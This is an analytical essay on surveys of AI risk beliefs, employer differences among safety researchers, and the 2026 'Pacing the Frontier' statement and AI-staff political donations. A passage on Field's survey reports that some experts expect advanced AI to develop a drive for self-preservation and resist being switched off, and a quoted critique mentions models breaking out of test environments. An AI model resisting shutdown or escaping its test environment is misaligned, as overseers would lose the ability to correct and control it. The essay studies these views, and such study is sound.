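Arguments about motives would be easier to settle if someone had asked many advocates how hard they think alignment is, where they work and which policy they want. Surveys since 2020 have covered parts of this and found that beliefs differ greatly between some organisations. But few also included questions about policy, and reported concern depended heavily on who answered and how the question was worded.

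### Safety leaders in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, run by a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Nine gave 70% or more.

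These leaders ranked policy work well above technical research. The organisers listed 14 sub-fields and let each person pick up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, and only 15% chose it.

Attendees' preference for policy work is weak evidence of how hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless would pick policy work, but someone who thinks alignment is going well and fears dictators would too. Someone who thinks the research is vital but already has enough money might also pick it. Other answers in the survey suggest a motive besides pessimism about alignment. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), attendees wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to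 seize power (+0.78 on average) and slightly less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over (−0.14).

The 25% isn't much evidence about it either, because the question named no cause and one attendee was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The organisers also did not offer a pause as an option, and one respondent wrote that it deserved its own category and the highest score. The published results don't give respondents' employers or show whether people who saw more risk had different priorities. They do split the answers by when people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI able to automate over 90% of jobs. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, and the rest leaned clearly towards spending less.

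In the comments under the results, one reader objected that the invitations had favoured a single intellectual cluster, centred on effective altruism organisations and a few shared offices. The reader guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Attendees had also received widely read memos that promoted AI-assisted takeover by humans as a priority, so their answers may partly have reflected what they had just read. An organiser accepted the point about the cluster as fair for an event of this kind but thought the memos mattered less, because attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

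Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because several groups that care about extinction, including MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic, fall outside the cluster. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups on the commenter's list were decently represented. Who attended matters more for the policy results than for the risk estimates, which varied widely anyway. If few people campaigning for a halt attended, the results could hardly reflect their reasons for wanting one.

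### Differences between employers

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) is one of the few surveys to record respondents' employers, though it is now over five years old. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. The second question comes much closer to measuring beliefs about alignment difficulty than an ordinary P(doom) question does, because it names misalignment as the cause.

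He later gave averages for some employers on the second question.

| Stated employer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All stated employers except MIRI | 26% | 28% |
| None stated | 35% | 45% |

MIRI's staff were already far more pessimistic than anyone else before the organisation began campaigning for a halt. This is some evidence that they did not become pessimists to justify the campaign, though years at MIRI could still have shaped their beliefs. OpenAI's staff were less worried than MIRI's, but not complacent. Their median was the same as that of all the non-MIRI respondents who named an employer, a group that included academics and grant-makers, so working at a frontier lab was not associated with unusual optimism in this small sample.

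Only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff, however, and none as DeepMind staff. Another 17 named no employer, and some of them may have worked at either. Bensinger worked at MIRI and warned that respondents might have adjusted their answers towards his known views. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a failure like the one in his first question above 10%. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 did.

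The answers also show why people can agree about a risk and still favor different policies. One respondent gave 20% for too little technical research and 50% for misalignment, explaining that deployment also matters and that the first question seemed to leave it out. Another gave 50% to both. They agreed on the danger from misalignment, but the first had more reason to want rules on how companies use AI, because research alone would leave more of that danger in place. A third respondent gave 10% and 50%, but added that a narrower reading of the second question would lower the 50% to about 15%.

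Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020, published in 2021, and found much less concern. They wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Their question also covered war and deliberate misuse, which should have made their figures higher than Bensinger's.

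Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had one MIRI respondent among the 43 who stated an affiliation, compared with five among 27 in Bensinger's survey. That explains part of the gap in the means, since Bensinger's overall mean falls from 40% to about 35% without those five people. It doesn't explain the gap in the medians, because his respondents from other named organisations still had a median of 26%. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked for any number, whereas Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal. They also surveyed more small policy institutes, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. Bensinger's survey included a frontier lab and still found more concern than theirs, which is not what we would expect if working at a lab simply made people report less concern.

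### AI researchers in universities and companies

Surveys of the wider field have large samples but record only the sector people work in. The research group AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that in 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and that 2,778 replied. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The median estimate was the same for university and industry researchers.

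In the same survey, 57% of those asked directly about alignment difficulty called the problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, after reading a short account of it by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But respondents in general did not want AI to slow down. When asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind China can't easily explain the result. Many AI researchers seem to think that alignment is hard and that faster progress would still be good.

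Those are totals, though, and the published results don't show whether the people who found alignment hardest were also the ones who wanted to slow down. "Industry" is also a broad category that groups a researcher at OpenAI with one at a bank.

A larger survey by University College London also found little difference between sectors. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only about 3% of those who answered an open-ended question named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that this share was similar in universities and industry. Company researchers were, however, more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

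In the UCL results, about half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is awkward for anyone who expects worry to produce caution, although different people within the group may hold the two views, since 95% of it named some other worry. Still, believing that very capable AI is coming can evidently lead people either to worry about these risks or to want faster development.

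### How the wording changes the answer

The surveys that asked for a probability produced medians from 5% to 50%.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 89 people at a public talk at Harvard, 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% |
| 44 people working on AI risk, 2021 | The future is drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
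| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | 10% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |

The two groups in the last rows came from the same AI Impacts survey, which assigned the questions at random, so their views should have been similar. But researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median than those asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is included in the second and can't be more likely. Describing a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

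The highest figure comes from the audience for a talk by Soares on his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, telling respondents to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to impede them. In the formula for P(doom), this assumption pushes b, the chance that someone builds the dangerous systems, towards 100%. The answer then depends more on alignment difficulty and less on hopes for government action, which makes the question more useful here. But people who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to resemble AI researchers in general, and this probably accounts for much of the gap between 50% and 5%.

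Some of these estimates also change easily. In the Harvard audience, the median rose from 50% to 70% after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. The median exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and it jumped from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. A newcomer's P(doom) may therefore reflect the last persuasive speaker they heard, and a belief that changes so quickly can hardly be the basis for a policy preference. Professionals' estimates are probably more stable.

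Some critics doubt that the numbers describe beliefs. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argued that most machine-learning researchers have no mental state corresponding to a probability of AI catastrophe and will just give a number if asked. AI Impacts cites another study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It doubts that this effect explains its own results. A person who meant 0.0001% would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and every version of its extinction question has produced a median of at least 5% since 2016.

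O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, instead of asking for probabilities. Of 3,718 answers, 11% concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3%, and alignment and control, which the team counted separately, for 4%. Together with the categories for advanced AI and disempowerment, these cover at most about 10% of answers, since one answer could fall into several of them. The team calls the 3% for existential risk a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

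The two kinds of survey can produce different results from the same beliefs, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation, and that misinformation worries all of them most. They would give a median extinction risk of 5% if asked for a probability, but none would mention extinction if asked an open-ended question about their biggest worry. The AI Impacts respondents came close to this pattern. Their median estimate for extinction was 5%, and 86% of those asked about AI-generated falsehoods said they deserved substantial or extreme concern.

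An open-ended question records only the worry that comes to mind first. A probability question makes everyone consider extinction, including people who had never thought about it. How people rank their worries might predict their policy views better than the probability they give, because a researcher who puts 10% on extinction but thinks mostly about jobs will probably campaign about jobs.

People can also refuse to answer a survey because they object to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part because he thought its questions assume an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, so many sceptics could have declined for the same reason. If they did, the median would be too high.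 AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI also had a median of 5%, which is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result.

The survey's funding raises a different suspicion, because it came from Coefficient Giving, the AI safety grant-maker. The reply is that funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of this money was spent on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

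AI Impacts has its own criticisms of the UCL survey, and the one about participation looks right. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 they invited. A survey with such a low response rate could easily miss or exaggerate a worry that only 3% of people put first.

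### Belief, employer and policy in one survey

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded the same people's estimates of AI risk, their employers and whether they support a pause, though several cover two of the three.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how far experts agreed with 50 safety practices for companies building AGI, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Experts who worked at those companies agreed more, on average, than those in universities or civil society. This is evidence against the idea that lab staff oppose safety measures. However, the list covered only what companies should do while building AGI, so the results are little evidence of who would support stopping.

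The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This links a belief to something like a policy view, but the respondents' careers were in government, where 47% had worked for the defence department and 36% for the State Department. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

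*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a plan to ask employees of frontier labs whether they would stop work on more capable AI for some months if enough employees at every other leading lab did the same. Their answers would measure support for a conditional slowdown among the people with the most to lose from one. To compare that support with beliefs about alignment, the survey would also need to ask how difficult they think alignment is.

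Of the existing surveys, Field's comes closest to covering all three. Field asked 111 experts about their beliefs, their type of work and when humanity should build AGI, with "never" among the options. The beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they favoured more caution. Experts who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement with the claim about switching AI off at 3.4 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with 1.8 for those who said AGI should never be built.

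Belief and policy preference were correlated, as the belief explanation predicts, but both also correlated with type of work. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, far below academics and people in industry, who were close together at 3.3 and 3.6.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement. Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from similar steps, such as avoiding being switched off. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for humans to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

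But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about these ideas, so the fear could have come first. The link is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Reading a short text on AI risk barely changed the experts' opinions. At Harvard, prior familiarity did not predict how worried people were when they arrived.

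The survey included too few safety researchers to support much about them. They made up 9% of respondents, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their average score on each of the nine belief statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered that part. With seven respondents, one person changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "agree" would shift the average by 0.4 points.

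Even with larger numbers, totals for each pair of answers would not be enough to distinguish the two explanations. For example, 40 of 100 lab employees and 80 of 100 non-profit employees might think alignment is very hard. Belief alone might then decide who supports a halt, or 40% of lab staff and 80% of non-profit staff might support one whatever they believe.

| Group | Halt supporters if belief decides | Halt supporters if employer decides |
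|---|---|---|
| 40 lab staff who think alignment is very hard | 40 | 16 |
| 60 other lab staff | 0 | 24 |
| 80 non-profit staff who think alignment is very hard | 80 | 64 |
| 20 other non-profit staff | 0 | 16 |

A survey that asked only about employer and policy would find 40 supporters of a halt at the labs and 80 at the non-profits in both worlds. One that asked only about employer and belief would also get the same results in both. One that asked only about belief and policy would be misleading in the second world, where 67% of those who think alignment is very hard support a halt, against 50% of the others. Belief has no effect in that world, and the difference appears only because pessimists are more common at the non-profits. To tell the worlds apart, an analyst needs the results for all four groups, especially the level of support among pessimists at labs and among optimists at non-profits.

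Those two groups are small and hard to survey. Bensinger had only 17 MIRI staff to invite to his survey in 2021, and a lab employee who favours a halt has reason to worry about being identified. Even if everyone answered, the results would not show whether jobs shape people's views or people with certain views end up in certain jobs. That would take evidence about their careers.

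## Comparing employees within and between companies: signatures and donations

AI company employees sometimes take a public position under their own names by signing a statement or donating to a political campaign. Many did one or both in mid-2026, and the records show where they worked, which allows a simple test of how far a job determines a policy stance. If jobs completely determined stances, colleagues would agree with each other and with their leaders, and staff at companies with similar interests would take similar positions.

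Disagreement among colleagues is evidence against the view that people's employers explain their policy positions, but their roles within the company still might. A co-founder of OpenAI and a safety researcher who joined last year have very different shareholdings, duties and career prospects, so a disagreement between them could reflect their interests. Agreement among colleagues is harder to interpret, because a company could produce it either by hiring people who already agree or by changing its employees' minds.

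### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement on preparing to slow AI that Amodei signed, appeared on 28 July. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop what is needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

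That is a request for preparation, and it leaves open whether anyone should slow down. Some headlines reported it as a call for a slowdown, such as ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). An analyst who relied on that headline would count more than 1,000 lab employees as supporters of a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that they did not want a pause. This was evidently true of only some signatories.

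The organisers chose wording that people with different views could accept. Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the statement, says it was easy to sign because it separates preparing to act from acting, avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", and does not spell out the threat of extinction. Soares, MIRI's president, thought it was too soft. He pointed to the phrase "address emerging risks", which could mean fixing models that break out of test environments or preventing machines from replacing humanity. He suspected that readers were meant to take the milder meaning and signatories the graver one. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and thinks it was the right choice for a campaign, but it makes it harder to tell from the signatures what the signatories want.

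### How many signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved late on 28 July, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Inherent and Microsoft. Stan (2026) gave the same total that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By 30 July the total had reached 1,273, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (Le360, 2026).

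Anthropic's staff supplied 47% of the signatures on 28 July although the company is much smaller than OpenAI, so raw counts understate how much more likely they were to sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared that evening's counts with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Other headcounts give different rates for the signatures akrolsmir recorded.

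| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,000 (TrueUp's estimate, July) | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (company filing, 30 September) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, 28 July) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, 28 July) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, 28 July, mainly Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Google | 191 | more than 100,000 (the whole company) | under 0.2% |

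LinkedIn probably overstates Anthropic's size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported that the company's registration filing listed about 5,300 employees two months later, after further hiring. The filing also listed roughly 940 at the end of 2024. If Anthropic grew steadily between those dates, it had 4,500 to 4,900 employees in late July, and 11% to 12% of them had signed. By the same reasoning, the estimate of 4,000 from TrueUp, a technology jobs site, looks too low.

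Google's rate depends much more on the choice of headcount. Its signatories include a security executive at Google Cloud and many software engineers who do not mention DeepMind, so dividing the total by DeepMind's headcount overstates the rate. Dividing it by Google's entire headcount understates the rate, because most Google employees have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Anthropic's signing rate would still be higher than OpenAI's after any plausible correction. OpenAI would need fewer than 3,500 employees, a third of what LinkedIn shows, for its rate to match even the lowest Anthropic figure in the table. So employer and stance are related here, though how strong the relationship looks depends on the measure. An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee, but across the three companies in Trask's figures, employer accounts for only about 2% of the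 variation in who signed. That percentage will be small for any act that few people take.

More than 85% of Anthropic's staff did not sign, even though their chief executive did. Some may not have heard about the statement in time, some may avoid petitions, and some may have wanted a stronger statement, so those who didn't sign were not necessarily opposed. It is also unclear how many people the organisers approached. Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on senior employees, and says that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. If the organisers reached only 1,000 people at Anthropic, 53% of those they reached signed.

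The higher rate at Anthropic has several possible explanations. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so worried people may prefer to work there. Its leaders have publicly asked for tools to slow AI down, so employees may have adopted their view or felt safe expressing one they already held. At least four in five of its staff had joined since the end of 2024, which left fairly little time for their views to change slowly. But people can pick up their colleagues' opinions within months, so the short tenures don't show which explanation is right.

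At the other extreme, Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), was conspicuously missing from the statement. Its employees may be less worried, more afraid to voice their worries, or outside the networks where the statement spread.

### Different stances behind the same signature

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories added a public comment, and these comments show disagreement even among four Anthropic employees. Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he did not think the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet, but that it might become so and the option to slow down was worth having. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that companies are trying to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to keep them under control, which she called "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately because she considered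 the risks too serious for voluntary commitments. Grace Atwood did not want research and development to slow at all, and took slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety research.

OpenAI employees' views ranged just as widely. Carroll's openness to an indefinite ban is the most restrictive position in the comments. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Joshua Achiam was unsure what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts governments with such powerful technology.

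Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, expected any attempt to pace automated research to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one during a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites comments like his as evidence that the signatories disagree with each other.

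These differences are hard to explain by employer, since people at the same company disagree. The comments fit the belief explanation somewhat better. Those who describe the present situation as desperate, like Clyde and Edwards-Appell, generally want more than preparation, while those who are calmer, like Hadfield, want an option they may never use. Similarly, Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are most likely and wants safety mechanisms in case they are needed.

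This is weak evidence, because only 6% of signatories commented, and people who write a short public justification will naturally make their beliefs match their conclusion. Many of the comments are about speed, competition or China and have little to do with alignment. In those that do address alignment, beliefs about it are less closely tied to policy positions. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how humans can oversee advanced AI, called oversight a tractable problem that needs more research and time. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also at Google, wrote that developers cannot yet test whether an AI system will keep behaving well when it matters. Dotiwalla sounds less confident than Kenton, but both wanted the option to slow down.

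The five anonymous comments offer a small check on whether employees hold back when their employers can identify them. If they did, the anonymous comments should express more alarm or criticism than the rest, but they don't. An Anthropic employee reports that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing beyond human control in two years or four, while a Meta employee complains that people have exaggerated the models' hacking abilities. Edwards-Appell's comment, which carries her name, is harsher than any of the five, and Swante Scholz at Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was making catastrophe more likely. However, employees who feared for their jobs could have written nothing, which was safer than commenting anonymously.

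The signatures are less informative than the comments. Amodei signed, and so did Hubinger and Coxon, who resigned less than two months later. The three disagreed about whether working at Anthropic was justified, but the list of signatures doesn't show that.

### What an endorsement does to a signature

A signature is good evidence of someone's beliefs only if people without those beliefs would be unlikely to sign. Company approval weakens that evidence, because employees can then sign without contradicting their employer and might even please a manager by doing so. According to Mowshowitz, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement by 29 July. Anthropic said it supported the petition and mentioned that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to the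 necessary tools.

Suppose that without an endorsement, 30% of employees who seriously fear losing control of AI would sign, as would 5% of other employees. Worried employees are then six times as likely to sign, so for an observer who started at even odds, the probability that a signer is worried rises to 86%. Now suppose an endorsement raises the two rates to 40% and 20%, because signing looks like ordinary loyalty. Worried employees are then only twice as likely to sign, and the probability falls to 67%. These percentages are invented, but an endorsement makes a signature weaker evidence of worry whenever it increases the signing rate proportionally more among unworried employees than among worried ones.

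It is difficult to say how many signatures this affects, because most predate wide knowledge of the endorsements and the public list gives no signing dates. Even without a formal endorsement, an employee who saw executives' names on the list would have had little reason to fear trouble for signing. It opens with several, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Staff at Google and Meta signed without a reported company endorsement, which makes their signatures somewhat more informative. But senior people had signed first there too, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist.

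Signers also risk only embarrassment, and the statement commits nobody to do anything. An act that required employees to risk or give up more would be more informative, especially one that put them in conflict with their own leaders.

### Donations at OpenAI

The June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat produced such a conflict. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, funded Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Bores, while some OpenAI employees gave money to support him. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates directly.)

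Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million, according to federal filings reported by Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Fearn describes the combined $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment to the group's wider effort. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that analysed filings from January 2025 to June 2026, also reports $50 million from the couple, but its total includes their support for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that backs President Trump. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, who narrowly lost, cost $6 million by Mission Local's count and about $8.2 million by Fearn's.

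OpenAI employees supported the other side with much smaller sums. By Mission Local's count, 16 of them gave $86,000 directly to Bores, and 17 gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a candidate for Congress in San Francisco. OpenAI's leaders had opposed Wiener's earlier AI safety bill. Other employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules and was founded partly to counter Leading the Future. No other OpenAI employee matched Brockman's support for Leading the Future.

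Mission Local reports that Guardrails Alliance received $205,000 from two OpenAI employees, and Fearn reports more than $215,000 from seven. The two reports are compatible. A filing lists $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher, and $5,000 from his colleague Gabriel Wu. Guardrails told reporters that the alignment researchers Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe had also given $5,000 each, and that at least three more current employees would appear in later filings. The $205,000 was over a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June.

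Whether we count dollars or donors matters even more here than the choice of headcount did for the statement. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, listed $12.6 million in donations from OpenAI employees to federal races as of early June. Over 99% of that was a single gift from Brockman to Leading the Future. In the same list, 11 people had given to Bores or Wiener and only Brockman had given to Leading the Future, so the dollar total makes OpenAI's staff look far more opposed to state AI rules than the donor count does.

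Cerón Uribe's donations are evidence against the view that working at OpenAI determines a person's stance. He gave at least $428,000 to candidates and groups on the opposite side from the company's president, and told reporters the decision was easy. He said years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules holding private companies accountable. This comes close to a statement against interest, since researchers usually gain nothing by publicly opposing a co-founder of their company.

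But the employees were opposing Brockman, which is not quite the same as opposing OpenAI. OpenAI maintained in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal, that the company had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, and that employees who donate speak for themselves. It also said it supports thoughtful regulation and strong safety standards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who has introduced an AI safety bill, and OpenAI staff gave Warner another $18,000. The day after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leaders seem to disagree with each other, so an employee who opposes one leader may agree with another.

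Brockman and his researchers also differ in more than their beliefs. As a co-founder, he presumably has far more money at stake in regulation, while a safety researcher's work becomes more valuable if the law requires more of it. Researchers also want the respect of colleagues across the field. The split at OpenAI is therefore compatible with each side following its interests, provided "interests" includes a person's role and social circle as well as the company's profits. Leading the Future denies that it wants no regulation, and says it favours federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. Some of the disagreement may be about which level of government should write the rules.

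### Donations at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, leaders and staff gave to the same side. Amodei gave $1 million in May to Public First, a super PAC that backs candidates who support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Mission Local counted $2.2 million in donations to Public First from five of his employees, more than twice his gift. Forty-five Anthropic employees also gave a combined $254,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

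| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Position on Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Against |
| Two OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 | For |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, OpenAI | Dream NYC, a super PAC | $200,000 | For |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 | For |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Public First | $1 million | For |
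| Five Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million | For |
| Daniel Ziegler, Anthropic | Dream NYC | $790,000 | For |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores's campaign | $254,000 | For |
| Kate Woolverton, Google DeepMind | Public First | $250,000 | For |

The totals for Anthropic's staff are less certain than Amodei's gift. They can vary with the date of the latest filing and with whether a reporter includes gifts that a group has announced but not yet disclosed, as the two counts for Guardrails Alliance show. A moderate error would not change which side the money supports.

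Amodei and Brockman run rival companies with similar reasons to fear costly rules and to welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, but they donated to opposite sides. If a frontier lab's commercial interests determined its leaders' politics, the two should have supported the same side. The theory could still hold if regulation suits Anthropic, with its reputation for safety, better than it suits OpenAI. That might be true, but the explanation would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the donations before seeing them.

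Shared belief and shared interest explain agreement among Anthropic's employees equally well. They may support safety laws because they are worried about AI, because the laws help their company, or because most of their friends at work support them. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that they also agree less than their donations imply. Hadfield and Edwards-Appell work for the same company and disagree about how dangerous the present situation is, but a two-sided election can hide such differences, and they would probably back the same side in a contest between Bores and Leading the Future.

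The two explanations would be easier to separate if Anthropic's leaders opposed, on commercial grounds, a proposal that people worried about alignment supported. If Anthropic employees then gave money to the proposal's supporters, their beliefs would be the better explanation. OpenAI's staff came close to this when they gave to Wiener after their leaders had opposed his bill. The donations don't show how Anthropic's staff would behave in the same position.

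A table of donations by company would make Google DeepMind look like a supporter of regulation because of a couple of people's convictions. DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Mission Local, but $250,000 of that was Woolverton's gift to Public First. Four people gave a total of about $19,000 to Wiener, at least half of it from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in July over DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon.

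### Who gives, and what a gift can show

Very few employees of these companies donated, but those who did gave large sums. Using the LinkedIn headcounts, 0.8% of Anthropic's employees and 0.2% of OpenAI's gave directly to Bores. In Transformer's list of OpenAI donors, the most common total to one candidate is $7,000, the legal maximum for a primary and general election combined. The five Anthropic employees who supported Public First gave an average of $440,000. Most employees could not have afforded to give that much, whatever they believed, and for those who could, it may have been a small part of their wealth.

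Donors also have unusual freedom to disagree with their bosses. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers have strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security, because companies would struggle to replace them. Sneha Revanur, president of Encode, took the OpenAI donations as a sign that employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" their leaders. Both observations apply best to sought-after researchers. A recruiter or a junior engineer might feel much less free to disagree and so not donate, in which case their views would not appear in the filings.

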